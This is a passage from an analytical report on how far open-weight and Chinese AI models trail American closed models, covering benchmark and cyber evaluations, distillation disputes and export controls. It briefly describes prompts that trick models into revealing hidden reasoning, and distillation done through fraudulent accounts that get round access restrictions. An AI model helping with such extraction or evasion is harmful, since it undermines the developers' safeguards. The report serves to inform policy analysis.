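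Using records from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025. But most of those firms still gave over 90% of their use to a single model. Azure did not yet sell Anthropic's models, so the records don't include Claude use that firms bought elsewhere. Having tried a second model should make it easier to switch later, but firms that relied mainly on one model would still have had to move nearly all their work.

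## Tests by government institutes and on unpublished tasks

Epoch's index and Arena's ratings are based mostly on material developers can study in advance. A developer can train a model on a public test's questions, or very similar ones, and can leave its worst results out of the announcement. Neither tactic helps much on a test the developer has never seen. The American and British governments' AI institutes both rely partly on unpublished tasks.

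### Public tests against private ones

An analysis of 17 benchmarks in spring 2026 found that the best open-weight models were four to six months behind the best closed models on public tests, but eight to ten months behind on private ones. The nine public tests included GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The eight private ones included FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and WeirdML, in which models write code to solve unfamiliar machine-learning problems.

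The analysts divided each test's scale into steps, usually of 5 percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing a step and the first open-weight model doing so. DeepSeek-R1, for example, crossed several steps 130 days after o1-preview, which gave a gap of 4.3 months on each test where this happened. The analysts discarded a gap if the test had no result for a major model that would probably have changed it. Claude Opus 4.7 made these judgements under their direction, and they overruled it several times, always to keep a gap it had discarded. About 110 gaps remained.

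This method can give longer figures than counting back from an open-weight model's latest score. In an invented example, closed models first reach 32% on a test in January and 44% in May. The best open-weight model stays at 28% until September, when a new one scores 42%. The new model crosses the 30% step eight months after a closed model did, and the 35% and 40% steps four months after. The last two steps count only once because they involve the same pair of models, so the average gap is six months. Raschka's rule would give four months, because a closed model first matched 42% in May.

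The analysts used the same method for public and private tests, so the method doesn't explain why the lag is longer on private ones. The most likely reason is training on public questions, but it may not be the only one. Private testers often use outside hosting companies that promise not to keep the questions, and a faulty setup at one of these hosts can lower an open-weight model's score without anyone noticing. OpenAI had some access to FrontierMath, and testers had sent questions from ARC-AGI, a private reasoning test, through the servers of closed-model developers. Both could have raised closed models' scores. All three reasoning tests were also private, so some of the extra lag may reflect weak reasoning rather than unfamiliar questions.

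### Two months or eight for DeepSeek V4 Pro

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) avoids the hosting problem by running open-weight models on servers it controls. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI 2026).

Like Epoch, CAISI uses item response theory, but it estimates the difficulty of individual tasks rather than whole tests and gives every task the same slope. On its scale, an extra 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek would solve half the time, Opus should succeed 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 93%.

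The centre converts scores into months by fitting one trend line to successive leading American models and another to successive leading Chinese ones, then comparing when the two countries reached the same level. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. If GPT-5 also scored about 800, the best American score had risen by about 57 points a month after its release. At that rate, the margin of error on DeepSeek's score, 28 points either way, amounts to only about two weeks of progress.

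The choice of tests matters far more. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, its model was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. The next table gives some of the centre's own results as percentages of tasks solved.

| Test | Kind of work | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| GPQA Diamond | Science questions | 90 | 91 | 96 |
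| SWE-Bench Verified | Software, public | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| PortBench | Software, unpublished | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning, semi-private | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 32 | 46 | 71 |

DeepSeek V4 matched Opus 4.6 on exam-style questions and trailed it on everything else. The two software tests give the clearest sign that keeping tasks unpublished affects the results. DeepSeek was 5 points behind Opus on the public test, where a model fixes bugs in well-known programs, and 16 points behind on the unpublished one, PortBench, where a model rewrites a program in another programming language. PortBench may also be harder for other reasons, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

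The centre had seen a similar pattern with an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025. In CAISI's evaluation, Kimi scored 93.1% on one mathematics test and GPT-5 scored 91.8%, but on the cyber test Cybench Kimi scored 40.0% and GPT-5 scored 73.5%.

### A shorter lag for GLM-5.2

Z.ai released the open-weight GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) finds its overall capabilities comparable to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its cyber capabilities comparable to those of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. The lag is therefore about six months overall and four in cyber. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on PortBench, against 60.7% for Opus 4.8.

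The estimates of eight months and six came from different sets of tests, so the fall between them may not reflect rapid catching up. The July evaluation left out abstract reasoning, in which DeepSeek V4 had trailed badly, and added a cyber test called ExploitBench. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 did no better than DeepSeek V4. Its clearest gain was on the older cyber test, where it scored 39% to DeepSeek V4's 32%.

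### Britain's comparison on cyber tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the lag only in cyber capabilities, because it wants to know how long defenders have before anyone can download today's best capabilities without safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) puts the lag at four to seven months. AISI had previously measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

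The first part of the comparison used 70 short tasks. Eighteen suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the eight hardest called for an expert with ten years or more. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which were both released four months earlier.

AISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. This may slightly overstate DeepSeek's performance, because Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, places its result between those of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which was more than eight months older than DeepSeek's model.

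The second part used simulated computer networks, where a model must carry out a long attack without human help. On one network of about 20 machines, the attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and was not a frontier model in cyber even when new. The published range of four to seven months therefore describes GLM-5.2, while DeepSeek was further behind on long attacks.

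AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stopped because it lacked the security skills for the next step or because it couldn't keep a long plan going. An inability to keep a long plan going would matter to customers with long projects of any kind.

The open-weight models were much cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on a network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On short tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek both always solved, Opus cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek 28 cents.

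CAISI found a much smaller saving because it compared DeepSeek with GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model of similar overall ability. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven tests, and its costs ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher. A customer who can accept a weaker model may therefore find a cheap closed one too.

### Kimi K3 and the lead that China had "erased"

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and said it would publish the weights by 27 July. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) cited Arena results in which Kimi beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites, and finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in the general text ranking. It also said Kimi cost 40% less than Opus. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) reported Moonshot's own claim that the model performed "competitively"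 with Fable 5.

A week after the announcement, the British and American institutes published their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They found Kimi K3 better than GLM-5.2 but far below the leading American models. On ExploitBench's 41 tasks, Kimi scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi never reached the benchmark's most severe outcome, which the most capable models reached on an average of 20 tasks.

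On the 32-step network attack, Kimi reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi finished the whole attack in one of its ten runs, while the two most reliable closed models finished in six and seven of theirs. The network had no active defenders, so the completed run does not prove that Kimi could attack a well-protected company.

UK AISI and CAISI did not convert these results into a gap in months. Moonshot's hosting of the model limited which tests they could run, and their overall cyber score for Kimi had a wide margin of error because it was based only on ExploitBench. The gap on the network attack was still large enough to be convincing.

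The headlines and the institutes' results cover different kinds of work. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous newsletter writer scaling01 (2026), reviews the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot had published. Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Of the 35, 24 tested vision or work as an agent, and none tested cyber capabilities.

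scaling01 then measured Kimi's lag on two indices. On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, the lag was between 1.2 and 1.6 months. On a preliminary version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, it was between 4.4 and 5.3 months. Both ranges come from counting back to the closed models just above and just below Kimi's score.

In July 2026, companies had an equal or better Chinese alternative for building web pages, but not for hard mathematics or long, unsupervised security work. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, training a model on another model's outputs, may explain the weak cyber results.

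Kimi K3 looked stronger in tests by the security firm Irregular. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on the firm's suite of long attack scenarios. Closed models solved their first scenarios in early 2026. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that Kimi had now done the same, which implies a lag of about half a year or less. But the strongest closed models were still better at turning partial progress into a finished attack.

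### Cyber results since August

By Z.ai's own figures, its next model, GLM-5.3, roughly matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding known software flaws but was well behind at exploiting them. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that GLM-5.3 had beaten Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, which tests finding known flaws. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives its CyberGym score as 84.5%, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, which tests the harder job of exploiting a flaw, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%.

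Epoch AI's cyber index is based on about fifteen benchmarks, most of which, Epoch notes, measure the harder job. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) used that index in October and found that GLM-5.3 matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. An index with more tests like CyberGym would probably have shown a shorter lag.

Irregular also ran GLM-5.3 through 13 multi-stage attack scenarios. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the model completed three of them at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but it trailed those of the leading models. Anthropic's researchers were more impressed. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote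 that models with capabilities similar to those of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April, "have now arrived". Anthropic's interest is unclear, because it competes with Z.ai but praising GLM-5.3 also supports its warnings about open weights.

The newest British result is the strongest evidence that open-weight models are still only a short time behind closed ones in cyber capability. In July the institute had warned that it could not predict from its estimate whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in the spring. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models on three new networks with stronger defences. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. Mythos 5 represented the closed frontier in June, so the lag was four to five months. Neither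 model completed the institute's hardest network.

### Why the estimates range from one month to ten

The table lists how far open-weight or Chinese models lag behind the closed or American frontier. It includes the general estimate from *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026).

| Tester | Work tested | Date | Lag in months | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
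| Analysis of 17 benchmarks | Nine public tests | Spring 2026 | 4–6 | Time between crossings of the same score |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks | Eight private tests | Spring 2026 | 8–10 | Time between crossings of the same score |
| CAISI | Five domains, DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About 8 | Item response theory and trend lines |
| Edwards and Emberson | General index | May 2026 | 4 | Daily average, allowing for error |
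| CAISI | Overall, GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | About 6 | Closest earlier American model |
| CAISI | Cyber, GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | About 4 | Closest earlier American model |
| AISI | 70 short cyber tasks | July 2026 | 4–5 | Closest earlier closed model |
| AISI | Simulated networks, GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Just under 7 | Closest earlier closed model |
| scaling01 | Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1.2–1.6 | Models just above and below |
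| scaling01 | Epoch's index, Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 4.4–5.3 | Models just above and below |
| Epoch AI | Reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 | Comparison on a single test |
| Lee and Barry | Cyber index, GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | 6–7 | Date when closed models had the same score |
| AISI | Three new networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | 4–5 | Closest earlier closed model |

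Estimates of the lag differ mostly because they test different kinds of work. Short coding jobs and exam questions give the smallest lags, while unfamiliar or very long tasks usually give the largest. For a customer whose work resembles nothing in the public tests, six to eight months is a better guess than four.

The testers also disagree about whether open-weight models are further behind in cyber than in general. Epoch found a longer lag in cyber, but the American centre found that GLM-5.2 was further behind overall than in cyber. Epoch's general index relies heavily on public tests, while the centre's overall score includes PortBench, on which GLM-5.2 did badly.

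The results also differ on whether the lag is growing or shrinking. The 17-benchmark analysis found that the lag was smallest around January 2025 and had grown since, while the British institute found that the cyber lag shrank between 2025 and 2026. Both could be right, since Chinese developers may have improved faster in cyber than in other areas.

There are several objections to the American centre's choice of tests. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues against judging models from every period by a single set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits models from a particular period. For example, GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview both scored at least 95% on all three of the centre's mathematics tests, which lowers the estimated lag.

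Other choices may push the estimate up. In the May evaluation, CAISI gave each of its five domains equal weight, so abstract reasoning, one of DeepSeek's weakest areas, counted as much as all the mathematics tests together. CAISI is also part of the US government, which has an interest in American models doing well. It committed to its tests before seeing the results, so it couldn't pick them afterwards, but the set could still have predictably favoured American models. DeepSeek V4 seems to have been about eight months behind on this mixture of work, and another reasonable mixture could move the figure by a month or two.

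Testers may also fail to get an open-weight model's best performance. AISI made no special effort to improve the performance of the models it tested, and it thinks its results slightly understate what open-weight models can do. When CAISI ran its mathematics tests without a prompt that Z.ai recommends, scores were 5 to 10% lower. On tests where the leading models are only a few points apart, a drop of that size could add months to an apparent lag.

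Giving every model the same number of tokens also hides the advantage of a low price. One network run with Opus cost $85, enough for about 70 runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Extra runs don't help if a model never succeeds, but a model that succeeds once in ten attempts, as Kimi K3 did, may be good enough for someone who can afford to keep trying.

The American models in these evaluations also differed from the ones on sale, because CAISI switched off their system-level safeguards to measure the most they could do. The joint test of Kimi K3 did the same. The versions on sale block some of what the tested versions could do, whereas GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten exploit-development tasks CAISI used to check its safeguards. For work that a closed supplier forbids, a model several months behind may already be the best one available.

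## How followers catch up

Z.ai and MiniMax, another Chinese developer of open-weight models, together spent less than a tenth as much on computing power in 2025 as Anthropic did, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). On those budgets, they could hardly stay within months of the frontier by working everything out themselves. They make up part of the difference by using other people's discoveries and part by training on the leading models' answers. OpenAI and Google can pay for huge numbers of experiments, so they need much less of this help. A policy that slows the Chinese companies may therefore leave the American ones as close together as before.

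### From GPT-3 to GPT-5

Ben Cottier's 2022 study of how models like OpenAI's GPT-3 spread found that the main obstacle was access to computing power, followed by a shortage of expertise. OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020, and Meta offered researchers a close equivalent, OPT-175B, two years later.

Computing power is still the main obstacle, but followers now catch up faster. On Epoch's scores, open-weight developers matched GPT-5 in about half the time they had needed for GPT-4. They did so even though the leading companies now keep secret much of the kind of detail OpenAI published about GPT-3. Followers can partly make up for the missing details by buying answers from the leading model and training on them.

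### Independent work, published research and staff

Companies that use similar chips and read the same papers can reach the same result without copying each other. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, but Cloutier and colleagues point out that every major laboratory was already publishing research in that area by mid-2024. DeepSeek's release of R1 four months after OpenAI's model is therefore weak evidence of copying. Rivals can also learn from a successful release which of many ideas is worth funding, even if they learn nothing about the method.

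A skilled team can come close to reproducing a model from published hints. A small group of academics nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model of protein structures, within seven months of its release, although little information was public. But even a follower that understands a new technique on the day it appears needs time to train a model with it, about three months in Epoch's example.

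Leaders learn from followers too, especially from those that publish their weights and methods. Fortune (2026) reported that the American startup Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its model, Inkling. Publication narrows the gap only if followers gain more from it than leaders do, and Epoch doubts that any extra gain comes close to offsetting a tenfold disadvantage in computing power.

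Researchers who change jobs take unpublished know-how with them. Some have left OpenAI for Mistral, but the best-funded companies can outbid most others. Epoch puts early-career pay at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Job moves therefore probably help American companies keep up with one another more than they help Chinese companies. But Chinese developers have plenty of expertise of their own. In written testimony to the House select committee on China in April 2026, Chan noted that as many as half of the researchers at leading AI conferences in 2022 were Chinese.

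### The same capability for less computing power

With better algorithms and data, developers need less computing power to reach a given capability. Epoch estimates that training DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations and that training OpenAI's o1 took ten times as many, though it calls the o1 figure speculative. Z.ai says that GLM-5.4, which it released in November 2026 and built on a 750-billion-parameter model, matches models three or four times that size.

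Falling costs alone would probably not produce a lag of only a few months. If the computing power needed for a capability halves every six months, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget would have to wait about 20 months to afford a capability the leader has just reached. The real lags are much shorter, so costs must be falling faster than that, or followers must be putting a larger share of their budget into a single model or getting help from elsewhere. The leader gets the same savings and can spend them on a stronger model.

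### Theft

A rival could catch up at once by stealing the leading model's weights. In testimony to a US commission on relations with China, Lohn (2026) described the leading American developers as relative newcomers with little experience of sophisticated espionage, whose business depends on giving huge numbers of people access to their technology. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies.

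One indictment isn't enough to tell how much theft helps followers catch up, and a company that had stolen a rival's weights would have good reason to hide it. The American developers have invested heavily in protecting their weights, but that doesn't stop a rival from training its own model on the answers they sell.

### How a model's answers become training data

In the original form of distillation, from 2015, a student model learns to match a teacher model's probabilities. If the teacher assigns a 70% probability to "river" as the next word and 25% to "stream", the student learns both numbers. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that companies selling access to a model don't reveal enough information for this. Followers instead collect the model's written answers and train their own models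 to produce similar ones.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes how a developer can use a stronger model to train its own. The developer sends the stronger model a large set of problems, such as programming tasks, and trains its own model to imitate the best solutions. It can also use the stronger model to clean up existing training data by finding duplicates and errors.

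A leading model's answers are more useful to followers if they include the reasoning behind them. Many American companies hide that reasoning, so some followers try to trick the model into revealing it. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* describes prompts that get a model to explain, after answering, how it might have reached its answer.

Followers can also use the stronger model to grade their own model's work during reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts difficult problems and receives a reward when it succeeds. A simple program can check a sum, but judging whether a large piece of software has been correctly translated into another programming language takes a very capable model.

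Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, can require little data. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Reuters found this case in a review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

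Distillation is not illegal in itself, and American companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is about distilling another company's model without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict using their models' answers to train competing ones.

### What American companies and agencies reported in 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The same month, Google disclosed an attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare. OpenAI told the House select committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, according to Just Security.

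Anthropic later accused Alibaba of a campaign larger than the other three combined. The table uses figures from *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October report by the US technology-policy group SCSP, and from Lambert's account of the February disclosures.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Reported targets |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 28.8 million | Software engineering, reasoning as an agent, long tasks |
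| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding as an agent, use of tools |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Coding, use of tools, operating a computer, vision |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, politically sensitive questions |

These are Anthropic's allegations about its competitors, and nobody outside the company has verified the counts. They cover only the campaigns Anthropic detected. CNAS adds that when Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

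In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory that added Z.ai and StepFun to the list of companies accused of distillation. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. They accused Moonshot of distilling 18 American models, including Fable 5, and said DeepSeek's famously low training cost of $5.6 million left out the cost of data it had obtained through distillation. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy called the allegations an attack on China's AI development.

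The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China reached a similar conclusion in a joint report on 20 November 2026. They found that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models", and that American firms were helping to supply data for training Chinese models. During their seven-month investigation, the committees requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, consulted American AI developers and received classified briefings.

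The chairmen's foreword relies on the findings of federal investigations for its account of the extraction. The three companies that supplied documents were customers for Chinese models, so their records could show why they chose those models but probably not how Moonshot or Z.ai had trained them. The finding therefore adds political support for the September advisory more than a new measurement.

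### How much of the progress distillation explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The volume of data was large enough to matter. Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives Moonshot and MiniMax 150 to 400 billion tokens between them. His own institute used 20 billion tokens to train Olmo 3 in the stage where a model learns to imitate good answers. On the same assumption, DeepSeek's share was between 1.5 and 3.75 billion tokens. Lambert considers that negligible, but Epoch notes that about 4 billion are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into another model. A small volume could therefore still have a useful effect, especially if the developer chose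 the questions well.

The best public measurements come from DeepSeek's own distillation of R1 into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. A version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, close to R1's 79.8%, while the smallest version, with 1.5 billion, scored only 28.9%. After looking at several such cases, Epoch guesses that distillation lets a developer reach broadly similar capabilities with several times less computing power, but not ten times less. If distillation cut the computing power needed to a third of the leader's, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power would still have less than a third of what it needed.

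Reinforcement learning further limits the benefit of distillation. A model has to learn from its own attempts at a problem, which another company's model can't make for it, and producing those attempts takes most of the computing power. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert argues that distillation is becoming less important as developers put more effort into reinforcement learning, though it remains useful when a model enters a new field. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) likewise says that answers from leading models give reasoning a good start but are not the main reason for Chinese progress.

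In *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, argues that the steady lag of a few months is evidence of distillation because it fits a regular cycle from extraction to release better than it fits independent innovation. But Google also took about three and a half months to match both o1 and GPT-5. Companies that copy ideas or train models on similar schedules could produce the same steady lag.

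A clean test of distillation's effect would require training the same model twice, with and without distilled data. CNAS estimates that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and no outsider has the necessary data. The nearest thing to an experiment is a delay at Z.ai. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) carried a Reuters report that Z.ai had missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved. At the time, Z.ai hoped to finish by the end of the year. The account comes from an anonymous source, but if it is right, losing some access to American models' answers delayed Z.ai by weeks or a few months, much less than one would expect if distillation explained most of its progress.

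### Kimi K3 as a test

Moonshot's Kimi K3 did well at coding and agent tasks but badly at cyberattacks, roughly as you would expect from a model trained on Claude's answers. The Decoder points out that Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with attacks, so a rival would have collected few answers to them. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5.

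Fable 5 is unlikely to be the source of most of Kimi K3's ability, because Moonshot announced K3 only 37 days after Anthropic released Fable. That left little time to collect answers, train on them and test the result. Lambert thinks training on Fable's answers probably had no effect on K3. The agencies could still be right that Moonshot extracted answers from Fable, since a company can make small additions late in training. Moonshot also had much longer to learn from earlier Claude models.

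Kimi's uneven scores aren't conclusive evidence of distillation either. A company with limited computing power might concentrate on coding because customers pay for it, and CNAS acknowledges that this would produce the same pattern.

Later models make it less convincing that followers were held back by a lack of answers from American models. By October Moonshot had Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the British institute found comparable to Mythos 5 on its new simulated networks. The House committees also name cybersecurity as a field where Chinese models are no longer reliably six months behind. If followers depended on answers from American models, they should have struggled most where American companies block the most requests. Either they got past the filters or they learned these skills largely through their own training.

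### What could lengthen the lag

Chinese developers have been using advanced American chips without importing them, by renting them in other countries' data centres. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) explains that anyone who supplies American chips to a data centre outside the US now needs an export licence if that centre provides Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At 40% of their rated speed, 750 H100s would take about five months to repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1 and, on Epoch's guess, more than four years to repeat that of o1. KIberblick also cites a report that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to developing Kimi K3.

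Chinese chips are unlikely to make up the shortage soon. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) calculated that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, its output would be less than half of Nvidia's. But the shortage also depends partly on US export decisions. CFR estimated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

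Measures against distillation are harder to enforce. Followers spread their requests over many accounts, cloud companies and resellers, so each company sees only part of the traffic. The September advisory suggested that American companies secretly give slightly altered answers to suspected distillers, which would also harm ordinary customers suspected by mistake. When OpenAI and Anthropic shut Moonshot out, it reportedly turned to models from Google and Meta (Constantin 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). Once one Chinese developer has distilled an American model into its own and published the weights, other followers can train on the Chinese model without fraudulent accounts.

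Interconnected, a newsletter on technology and China, predicts that a complete cut-off would be only a temporary setback, and would hurt independent developers more than large technology companies with their own data. Moonshot and Z.ai would therefore be hurt more than ByteDance, which owns TikTok and has an enormous supply of video.

AI systems may also speed up their own developers' research. The company with the best model and the most computing power can run more copies of it to write code and carry out experiments. In April, Epoch thought the gains were perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. The leader could then pull further ahead of its followers even if the difference in computing power stayed the same. A leader that keeps its best model to itself can use it for research while preventing followers from distilling it.

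### Which followers each measure slows

Export controls don't give OpenAI or Anthropic an advantage over the other, since both can buy advanced American chips. Limits on distillation probably matter little between them either, because each has strong models of its own to generate training data. Lambert notes that leading companies keep some models purely for that purpose. Ideas and staff can also still move between the two companies. An American developer that refuses a customer can therefore expect these policies to give it little protection from its nearest rivals, even if they slow Moonshot considerably.

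American open-weight developers are in between. They can buy the chips if they can afford them and, like Thinking Machines, can learn from Chinese models that anyone may download. A faster research cycle inside the leading company could leave all its followers further behind, including the closed American ones.

### Up to nine months behind

In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) estimated that Chinese models could lag by up to nine months, citing export controls, China's still-maturing chips and the crackdown on distillation. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* gave an even bleaker account of the companies' prospects. A nine-month lag would have precedent, since Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14.

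Slower releases alone could produce a lag that long. Moonshot expects the interval between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad. If each new model is three months behind when it comes out, and the lag grows until the next one arrives, the lag averages six months with a release every six months and nine months with a release every year. Smaller updates, or a good model from Alibaba, would shorten the lag for China as a whole.

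Forecasts that Chinese developers would stay far behind have been wrong before. Fortune reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had not expected a Chinese model as close to the best American ones as Kimi K3 for at least another six months. Cloutier and colleagues found that in each new era of AI, open-weight models have caught up in about half the time they took in the previous one. DeepSeek took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, while Moonshot took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5. But that trend rests on only three eras, each with its own set of tests, and catching up with GPT-5.2 took six months. Kimi K3 also scored above Fable 5 on the researchers' tests, although they still prefer Fable for their own daily work.

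All of these results come from models trained before the November rule, so they can't show how well Chinese companies will cope with it. If the rule holds, an average lag of about nine months is plausible for Moonshot or Z.ai, but less likely for the best Chinese model at any given time. GLM-5.5 could slip into the first quarter of 2027 or later, and KIberblick expects Kimi K4 in mid-2027 if Moonshot loses all its foreign computing power.

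## What bargaining theory predicts when a near-equal supplier exists

A rival that is only a few months behind gives the buyer an alternative supplier. Economists have long studied bargaining between one buyer and one seller, and a hypothetical contract is enough to show how such a rival changes that bargaining.

### Dividing the gain from a deal

Suppose a government department wants to use Company A's model for two years. The model is worth $240 million to the department and costs Company A $40 million to supply, so a deal produces a gain of $200 million. Any price between $40 million and $240 million leaves both sides better off than no deal.

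*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) sets out conditions for choosing among such deals. The parties should not settle on one deal if another would give both of them more. If their positions are identical, they should gain equally. The choice should not change if deals they would not have chosen anyway are ruled out, or if either side's satisfaction is expressed in different units. Nash proved that the only rule that meets these conditions is to choose the deal with the largest product of the two gains. If the department gains *x* million dollars, the product is *x*(200 − *x*), which is largest when *x* is 100. The department therefore pays $140 million, and each side gains $100 million.

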